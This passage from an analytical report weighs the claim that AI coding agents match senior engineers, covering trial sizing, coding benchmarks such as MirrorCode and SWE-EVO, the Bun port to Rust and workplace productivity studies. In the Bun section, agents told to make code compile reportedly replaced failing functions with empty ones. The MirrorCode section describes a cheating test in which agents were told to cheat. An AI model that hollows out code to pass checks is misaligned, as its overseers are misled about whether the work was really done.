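The paired interval is 11.1 points wide. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is 11.1 / (2 × 1.96), or about 2.83 points. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of tasks, 100, gives a standard deviation of about 28 points for the difference on a single task.

With that number, the required size of a trial is

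n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the per-task difference and δ is the margin. The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing an agent that falls short by exactly the margin at 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that an agent exactly as good as the engineers has an 80% chance of passing. For a 5-point margin,

n = 7.85 × 28.3² / 5² ≈ 250 tasks

With 250 tasks, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so the agent passes at a 5-point margin if its measured shortfall is less than 1.5 points. An agent with no true shortfall will still fail one trial in five by chance. A 10-point margin requires about 63 tasks for the same failure rate.

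Medical researchers use nearly the same calculation. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, the plan for a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, uses a margin of 5 units and a standard deviation of 13, which gives 107 patients in each group. That trial needed two groups because each patient received only one of the drugs. An agent and an engineer can both work on the same ticket, so one set of tickets is enough. If they worked on different tickets, each would need about 430 tickets.

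Researchers planning such a trial conventionally assume that there is no true difference, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains. The number of tasks needed depends heavily on this assumption. If the agent is really 2 points worse, which is still within a 5-point margin, the trial needs about 700 tasks for the same power, but about 130 are enough if it is 2 points better.

The calculation also assumes that differences between a person and an agent vary as much as those between Opus 5.5 and Astra. Nobody has measured this, and they could easily vary more. The 28 points are the largest value among the eight pairs that Vrdoljak and colleagues compare, but all of those pairs are language models. Each model's score is also an average of five runs, whereas an engineer does a ticket once. If single attempts by different engineers at the same ticket had a standard deviation of 30 points, a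 trial with one engineer per ticket would need about 520 tasks instead of 250. A pilot with a few dozen tickets could measure the variation before anyone decides on the final number of tasks.

A merge-or-refuse verdict would require even more tickets. Suppose that maintainers accept 60% of the changes from each side, and that any two verdicts on the same ticket have a correlation of 0.4. With one attempt per side, a 5-point margin requires about 900 tickets. Two engineers and five agent runs per ticket would reduce this to about 320, as long as the same tickets are difficult for the agent and the engineers. Researchers could also ask maintainers for a graded score, but a parity claim about mergeable changes would still depend on the verdicts.

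### Several tickets from one codebase

So far the calculation has treated every task as independent. That is nearly true in ExpertCrowd-SWE, where most projects supply a single task. A trial on novel codebases would probably take several tickets from each, because few companies would open a private codebase to researchers for just one. If an agent does badly on one ticket because it misunderstands the system's design, it will probably do badly on the next one from the same codebase too, so the second result adds less information.

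The standard correction, described for classroom studies in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, multiplies the number of tickets by

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of tickets per codebase, and ρ (rho) measures how similar results within a codebase are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Most values in practice are between 0 and 0.2. With ρ = 0.1 and the original 250 tasks, the requirement becomes:

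| Tickets per codebase | Multiplier | Total tickets | Codebases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 475 | 48 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 850 | 34 |

The trial needs at least 25 codebases, however many tickets each one supplies. Miller found that treating grouped tasks like these as independent can make the reported uncertainty a third of what it should be. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench takes its 100 tasks from just 12 repositories. If the correlation between results from the same repository is ρ = 0.1, those 100 tasks carry about as much information as 58 independent ones.

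The 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are grouped in a less obvious way, by author, because only 17 engineers wrote them. An author may tend to write vague tickets or strict criteria, and the published intervals do not account for that. If the correlation between tasks by the same author is ρ = 0.1, Opus 5.5's margin of error grows from ±4.7 to about ±5.7 points.

This report's version of the claim also limits how many codebases may show a shortfall of 10 points or more. Checking one codebase for a shortfall that large takes about 63 tickets from it, whereas using a few tickets from each of many codebases gives a better estimate of the average. A trial on an ordinary budget will therefore have to estimate how much the shortfall varies across codebases without reaching a firm conclusion about each one.

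Labour is the main expense. With three tickets from each of 100 codebases, two engineers per ticket and a learning day for each engineer in each codebase, the human arm takes 800 paid days. A 10-point margin reduces this to about 200 days and 25 codebases. A large AI developer or a government institute could afford that, but a 10-point margin is too wide for a hospital software company that can tolerate a shortfall of only 1 point.

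### Harness, effort and limits

All seven models ran on a platform from the startup HUD, which gave each one the kind of tools its developer trains it to use. Astra got a command shell, the Claude models got a shell and an editing tool, and Gemini got seven tools. No model ran in its developer's own product, such as Codex or Claude Code. Part of a gap between two models could therefore come from differences in their tools.

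The difference in harnesses seems unlikely to matter much for the top two. Snorkel AI ran both in the same simple harness and also found Opus 5.5 slightly ahead, by 61.8% to 60% on tests and 39.3% to 36.8% when code quality counted too. On another Snorkel AI benchmark, for designing software libraries, Astra scored 45.1% in the simple harness and 44.1% in Codex.

Willison points out that giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair but doesn't measure the quality of each company's harness. A parity trial should test the product that a company would use, with its normal harness, because the parity claim is about that product.

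The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested each model only at the platform's default high setting, which was the maximum for Opus 5.5 and Astra, so their results give little evidence about lower settings. They report steps and time but not the cost of a run, which can differ a lot between models. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) put the average output cost at $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.98 for Claude Fable 5.

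Every run had a limit of 1,000 steps, where a step is one turn by the model. Astra took a median of 33 steps and Opus 5.5 took 160, although Astra's score was only 3.6 points lower. A tight step limit would therefore have penalised Opus 5.5 far more. Steps have no human equivalent, so a time limit, such as the 20 hours per task in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, is easier to apply to both engineers and agents. A parity trial could set a limit of one working day and also cap the agent's spending.

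How runs that hit a limit are treated could decide which model ranks first. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated 27 runs by Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2 by Grok 4.6, but none by Astra. If Opus 5.5's 27 runs had counted as extra attempts with a score of zero, its average would have fallen from 67.3% to roughly 64%, almost level with Astra's 63.7%. Zero may be too harsh, since an unfinished change can earn partial credit. But a user whose agent runs out of budget has to pay for another attempt.

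### Selection and commercial interests

Choosing tasks that were hard for current models may have affected the ranking as well as lowered the scores. Authors tested each task with five runs of Claude Opus 5, and tasks that Opus 5 fails could be unusually hard for closely related models.

Toptal makes money by supplying freelance engineers, so it benefits if agents appear to fall short of them. It also sells to the companies whose models it tests. Toptal's *ExpertCrowd and HUD Collaborate to Advance AI Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes ExpertCrowd as a platform for training and improving AI models, and HUD runs a marketplace where AI developers license training data. Three days after that announcement, Toptal (2026) launched an AI services company that had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the top two models.

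These interests conflict, and nothing in the results suggests that Toptal favoured anyone. A developer that buys training tasks from the same pool of experts could still raise its benchmark score without seeing any of the 76 private tasks. Outsiders can inspect and rerun the 24 public tasks, which is enough to find a badly broken grader, but Opus 5.5's score on so few tasks would have a margin of almost 10 points either way.

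## Testing work that takes weeks

A parity trial built on one-day tickets leaves out much of what companies pay senior engineers for. Suppose a company wants a system for booking meeting rooms. For a weekly meeting, the design that is quickest to build stores 52 separate bookings. Another takes longer to build but stores a single rule, "every Tuesday at ten", and works out the dates from it. Both pass every test for the first ticket, so a trial that stops there scores them equally. Three months later, someone asks to move all the future Tuesday meetings to Wednesday. This takes an hour with the rule but could take days with the 52 bookings, because the system kept no record of which bookings belong together.

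Errors also accumulate over long work. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without an error only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If automatic checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent repairs those, that rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%. But no check would flag the 52 bookings, because nothing is wrong with them until the request changes.

### MirrorCode

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, agents have to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. METR funded the benchmark and helped develop it (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). The 25 programs all run from the command line and include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent can run the original program with any input and read the output. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests, which it can run at any time. It has no internet access and has to work out the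 structure of the new program itself.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Grading happens in a separate environment without the original program, so a new program that calls the old one fails. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

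The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but this is not a measured time. Strictly, no agent solved the task, because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for editing dates.

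In the longest run that Epoch AI describes, a model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model had solved any of the large programs when the benchmark launched in June 2026. Opus 4.7 had the highest average score at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. The small programs, which all the tested models reliably rebuilt, raised these averages. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, which might be good enough for a calendar utility but not for a cryptography tool.

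The current leaderboard is harder. It drops the small programs and has agents rebuild 15 medium and large ones, generally once in Go and once in Ada, a language with much less public code. Agents get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with limits of seven days and 10 billion tokens (the units of text that models process). The time limit would have stopped the 19-day run. Epoch AI warns against comparing these scores directly with those in its paper, which used all 25 programs and set no time limit.

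### Whether the result carries over to unseen code

The target programs are open source, so models have probably trained on their code. Epoch AI screened the programs for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several that passed the screen but failed on some that showed signs of memorization. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but was not the main factor, and it expects the measured abilities to carry over to an unseen codebase.

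The screen shows that memory is not enough for success and suggests that agents can succeed without it, but it doesn't show how much memory helps. The memorized programs may also have been larger, so agents could have failed on them because of their size despite remembering some of the code. A better test would compare programs of similar size, including some that engineers wrote for the benchmark and never published. Epoch AI keeps three targets private, which is too few for such a comparison.

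"Carry over to an unseen codebase" could also mean two things. MirrorCode is reasonable evidence that an agent could rebuild a company's private program, given the same access to the running program, its documentation and its tests. It is weak evidence that an agent could safely change a large private codebase that other people wrote, because the agent in MirrorCode starts from nothing and never has to read other people's code or follow their conventions.

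A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) made the related objection that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can complete them in small pieces. This seems fair for a toolkit of 40 commands but less convincing for a programming language, whose parts depend on each other. But in April, Claude Opus 4.6 reached its token limit before it finished rebuilding one such target, the language Pkl. Epoch AI thought a bigger token budget would plausibly be enough, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026).

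*ProgramBench* (2026) sets a similar task with less guidance. The executable and its documentation are the agent's only evidence of what the program should do, so the agent also has to decide which behaviour to investigate.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner thought a rewrite in Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did it in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

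The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The work up to the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

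The existing code and tests specified nearly everything the new program should do. Agents translated 1,448 files one by one, so they could look up the intended behaviour in the old version. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The compiler also listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

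Sumner made the decisions that neither the code nor the tests could settle, including whether to leave Zig, whether to replace everything at once, and whether to keep the old structure so that the team could still maintain the result. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting the rest. Sumner also had to correct the process several times. Agents working in the same folder ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and a few hours later this had stopped.

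The finished port passed the whole test suite on all six platforms, with no tests removed or skipped. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes that code from release builds. The code inside one such assertion added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page during development, so refreshing worked in the developers' debug builds but could fail in release builds.

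In another case, the port contained a placeholder value of 64 where the old code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit.

More regressions may appear. Willison confirmed in July that Claude Code was already using the Rust version, but Bun's latest regular release was still the Zig version. But the port has clear benefits, such as lower memory use, and Sumner lists 128 bugs in the Zig version that it fixes.

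The port is impressive evidence of how much work agents can do under an expert's supervision, but it doesn't show parity with senior engineers. Bun's code is public, Bun's creator supervised the agents, and the estimate that the work would take three engineers a year comes from someone whose employer sells the model.

### Three tests with less to copy from

Three other benchmarks cover large jobs where the agent has no working program to imitate. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build systems from published standards. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses long course assignments and tasks from everyday engineering. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has agents turn one release of a Python project into the next.

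| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical size | Feedback from the grader | GPT-5 family's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-AGI | 22 | 1,000 to 10,000 lines of new code | Pass or fail after each submission | 86.4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | Over 1,000 minutes of expert time | None in the main test | 15.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 611 changed lines in 21 files | None | 25.0% (GPT-5.4) |

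The same model, running in the same product, scored 86.4% on SWE-AGI and 15.0% on LongCLI-Bench, even though the SWE-AGI tasks are longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each SWE-AGI task would take an experienced developer weeks or months, whereas the 1,000 minutes for a LongCLI-Bench task is about two working days. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

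In SWE-AGI, agents write software such as a C parser in MoonBit, a young language with little public code. Each task supplies the relevant standard, a fixed interface and a tenth of the tests, and agents can resubmit until the hidden tests pass. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Both solved all six easy tasks and did worse on the hard ones. Because they must write in MoonBit, agents can't copy a ready-made solution line by line, but the models have seen many C parsers in other languages, so only part of the task is novel.

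LongCLI-Bench is harder partly because Feng and colleagues started with 958 course assignments and 50 real workflows, then removed the tasks that were easy for Codex. On the 20 that remained, the best pass rate was 16.7%, shared by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.6 worked for only 18 minutes on average, and in 38% of its attempts it met less than 30% of the requirements. Depending on the model, 12% to 30% of attempts also broke something that had worked. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and found few simple coding slips. More often, the agent repeated a failing command, mistook a fault in its environment for a fault in the code, or forgot an earlier constraint.

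Opus 4.6 solved many more tasks when it received feedback. With three independent attempts per task, it solved 25% of the 20 tasks at least once. When it saw the test results after each attempt and could improve its work, it solved 55% by the third round. The extra attempts alone can't explain that difference, but it amounts to only six tasks. The agent may also have adapted its code to those particular tests.

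In SWE-EVO, an agent gets a project's release notes, with the text of any linked tickets, and must make all the changes for the next version. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% on SWE-EVO. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar drop for GPT-5 and correctly argues that success on isolated issues doesn't establish sustained planning. But the drop doesn't show that poor planning caused it, because an agent that resolves 72.8% of single issues would complete a bundle of five independent ones only about 20% of the time (0.728⁵). The SWE-EVO tasks that no agent solved averaged almost 15 pull requests each.

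One set of SWE-EVO results is also hard to believe. The abstract gives 25% as the best score, but the results table lists the Chinese model GLM-4.7 at 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another. Le and colleagues attribute that gap to harness sensitivity. But they report that roughly 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and harness, so no model could have scored much above 36%. Either that count left out some of the runs or one of the figures is wrong.

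None of the three papers tests a model newer than GPT-5.4, so their scores are a poor guide to what Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra can do. These newer models still struggle with some multi-stage work, at least by a strict standard. Snorkel AI's SlopCode Bench divides 36 problems into 196 successive stages and measures how bloated the code becomes. By its strictest definition of a solved stage, Astra scored 16.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 14.3%.

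### When someone has to decide what is correct

Agents have done best on long work with an exact specification and automatic checks. In MirrorCode, the original program defines the correct output. The Bun port had the old code and more than a million checks, and SWE-AGI has published standards and repeated verdicts on the agent's work. Under these conditions, an agent can find and fix many of its own mistakes, so it can work for days without drifting far from the goal.

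Other long work begins with someone deciding what counts as correct. In Every's rewrite task, for example, the engineer had to choose which part of the system should determine the current text of a document. A poor choice doesn't cause an error message, so more time and computing may only produce more code built on the same mistake.

Senior engineers often turn the second kind of work into the first, as Sumner's translation rules did for Bun. LongCLI-Bench gives a rough measure of how much this helps. When a person gave Opus 4.6 a plan with no code details, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, without any feedback from the tests. Adding human guidance during the work raised it only to 61.7%. The requirements were already explicit, so the plans mostly helped with how to do the work. If the request were vague, someone would also have to find out what the users want.

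None of these benchmarks properly tests that. SWE-EVO comes closest, because release notes leave some details open. A language model that classified GPT-5's failures attributed more than 60% of them to misread instructions, but nobody checked those labels against human judgement. The hidden tests still use the choices of the project's own developers as the standard for correctness. Each task also starts from a release that humans wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier design.

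### How to build such a test

A better test would start with a private codebase and a problem whose solution nobody has specified. Each agent or engineer would then continue from their own code through several stages. For the booking system, the stages might be:

| Stage | Request | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "People keep turning up to find their room taken. Please sort this out." | Whether the participant finds the cause before writing code |
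| 2 | Move a weekly meeting to a new day from a given date | Whether the first design can absorb a change |
| 3 | Hide the titles of private meetings, although reception needs them | Whether the participant notices the conflict and asks about it |
| 4 | An engineer who has not seen the code adds a standard feature | How easily someone else can maintain the result |

Participants shouldn't know the second-stage changes in advance, but a sensible engineer should be able to anticipate some of them. If nobody could, the second stage would reward lucky guesses. Researchers can take the changes from the real history of a similar private system, which is safer than inventing them because invented changes might suit one design.

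Someone has to play the office manager and answer questions from a fixed sheet of facts, giving everyone the same answers and volunteering nothing. One fact on the sheet might be that most double bookings come from an assistant who books by phone, which a participant would learn only by asking. An agent that never asks might build an elaborate locking system that doesn't address the cause. Asking also takes up the manager's time, so the researchers should record how much of it each participant uses.

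Automatic tests would cover only what every acceptable solution must do, such as never confirming two bookings for the same room and time. The researchers would rerun them after each later stage to catch regressions. For the remaining decisions, several maintainers would agree before the trial on which choices are acceptable, which are not, and why. They would review each participant's code and a short note explaining the design, without knowing who wrote either. Choices the maintainers can't agree on shouldn't affect the score.

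In the last stage, the researchers time a new engineer adding a feature to the finished code. If the feature takes two days in the agent's version and half a day in the engineers' versions, the agent has saved time by leaving work for someone else. The researchers should test several new engineers, because one slow person could easily produce the same difference.

Such a trial would be expensive. Feng and colleagues needed about 40 hours to build each of their tasks, and tasks for this trial would take longer. With 12 codebases, two engineers on each and three weeks of work, the human arm alone would take 360 paid days. If the differences between agent and engineers vary as much as those between Opus 5.5 and Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the result would be uncertain by about 18 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a very large gap but not to establish parity. Testing for non-inferiority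 with a 10-point margin would take about 63 codebases and 1,890 paid days.

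## Checking the claim against results at work

Companies use agents every day on private codebases, and researchers have studied the results at some of them. Most of these studies measure how much engineers produce with AI, not whether an agent matches an engineer.

### What parity would look like in a workplace

If an agent had parity with senior engineers on a company's tickets, a manager could assign the next ticket to either and expect about the same result. The agent would finish about as many tickets without help as a senior engineer does. Its changes would take no longer to review and would cause no more bugs, outages or reverts (cases where a team undoes a merged change).

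Faster work is not on that list, because an agent far below parity can still save time. Suppose an engineer needs four hours for a typical ticket, and needs 20 minutes to hand it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds on 30% of tickets and the engineer does the rest by hand, the average ticket takes

20 + 0.7 × 240 = 188 minutes

That is 22% less than four hours, even though the agent fails on seven tickets out of ten. With these numbers, the agent saves time if it succeeds on more than one ticket in 12.

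An agent as good as a senior engineer might also speed up a team very little. If each change needs half an hour of review and the team can spare ten hours a day for reviewing, it can merge at most 20 changes a day, however many good ones the agent writes.

The share of code that AI writes is no better as a test of parity with senior engineers, because an engineer who dictates every function and corrects each one three times can truthfully report that AI wrote all the code.

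### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced developers working in open-source repositories they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

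The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

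The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting work into more pieces when using AI could not make them look more productive. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without an adjustment for this, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well.

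It was hard for an assistant to help in this setting because the developers already knew their code, which averaged 1.1 million lines per repository. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups in unfamiliar codebases. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The gap of 39 percentage points between the effect developers believed AI had and the measured effect is still relevant, because many later claims about AI at work rely on what engineers believe.

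### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up.

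METR has little confidence in these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut five of them to four hours each and make no difference to the others, reducing the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, and AI reduces their total from 60 hours to 54, a saving of 10%.

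Losing the developers who benefit most from AI also lowers the estimated speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It is unclear which way other problems skew the results. For example, developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated how much the missing tasks might matter. The speed-up across all the published data was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This estimate is deliberately high, but it could still be too low, because the missing tasks may be unlike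 any that developers submitted. One developer told METR that they avoid tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

METR has since tried other methods. In one, it used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff, how long an engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI, which made similar estimates for engineers on OpenAI's Codex team, explains that such estimates run high because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

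In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial had measured a slowdown in that period among a different group of developers. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

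AI has therefore probably become a real help to experienced developers since early 2025, but the size of the gain is uncertain. None of these studies measured an agent working alone.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for engineers to double the pull requests they merged each month within a year, and the company put no limit on their spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

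The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave estimates as low as 1.14, and developers chose for themselves when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

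The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Quality appears to have largely held up. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts fell slightly as a share of the total. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely to be merged as those without it.

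This does not necessarily show parity, because an engineer was responsible for each developer's pull requests and could discard or repair an agent's failed attempt before anyone else saw it. The label may also have been applied to safer changes.

Getting a change merged had also become easier. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when people review a smaller share of the changes.

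The revert rate has a similar weakness. AI use multiplied reverts per developer by about 1.4 and pull requests by 1.8, so the share of pull requests reverted fell. He and colleagues could not measure defects, outages or how easy the code was to maintain. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but do not rule out a slower decline.

Other data suggest that this is a real risk. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. It reports that by May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Writing more code of the same quality would raise bugs per developer, but not incidents per pull request. These are a vendor's figures, though, and they don't come from an experiment.

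Thinner review also extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for changes with and without signs of AI use.

He and colleagues' most useful result for the question of novel codebases is the difference between old and new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimate was 12%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Age may not explain the difference, because the company's oldest code is a Ruby system from 2012, while the newer repositories use more modern technology. Still, a buyer with mostly old systems should not expect the company-wide doubling.

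### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at a much larger group, of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

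| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work between the two, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these inputs, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code and effort have equal weight at one stage and effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only 26%.

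The study also found that new apps became more common in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may take longer to find them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

A 30% rise in releases could therefore come from an agent that matched senior engineers, if people still had to approve every release, or from one that wrote large amounts of mediocre code. The study also mostly covers public projects and leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

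### What the company figures count

Anthropic has reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, according to Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*. The figure counts only merged code, so it leaves out failed attempts. The State of AI adds that this output depends on an enormous amount of reviewing, testing and incident handling.

AI can write a large share of developers' code while raising their output only slightly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by developers in the United States. According to the abstract published with the study's data in 2026, this raised output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%.

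Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert this into a gain in researchers' total output, using a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. But AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed, though this estimate is very imprecise. Dividing M by 1.8 lowers U to about 2.1.

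Kwa's best guess is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Engineers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that charts how a project's tasks depend on each other. This adds to M without adding much value. Even if Kwa is right, 2.5 applies to researchers working with agents and doesn't measure how agents compare with researchers.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its workforce. Commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. In employee-directed sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person.

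The 80% could mean that agents are so capable that people can't keep up, or that they often get stuck and need help. If an agent works for two minutes and then waits eight for a reply, the engineer may have spent all eight finding a mistake, or may have been busy with other agents and then approved the work in ten seconds. Both cases count as 80% waiting. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to report what the replies contained.

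Other results from the same study suggest that supervising AI takes a lot of work. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. On some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%*, 2026). One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*).

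Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while its technical staff kept growing. This suggests that agents currently replace junior work more easily than senior work. If they could fully replace senior engineers, the company would probably need fewer of them too. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year, and fast growth can also change whom a company hires.

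### Who wrote the code and who is responsible for it

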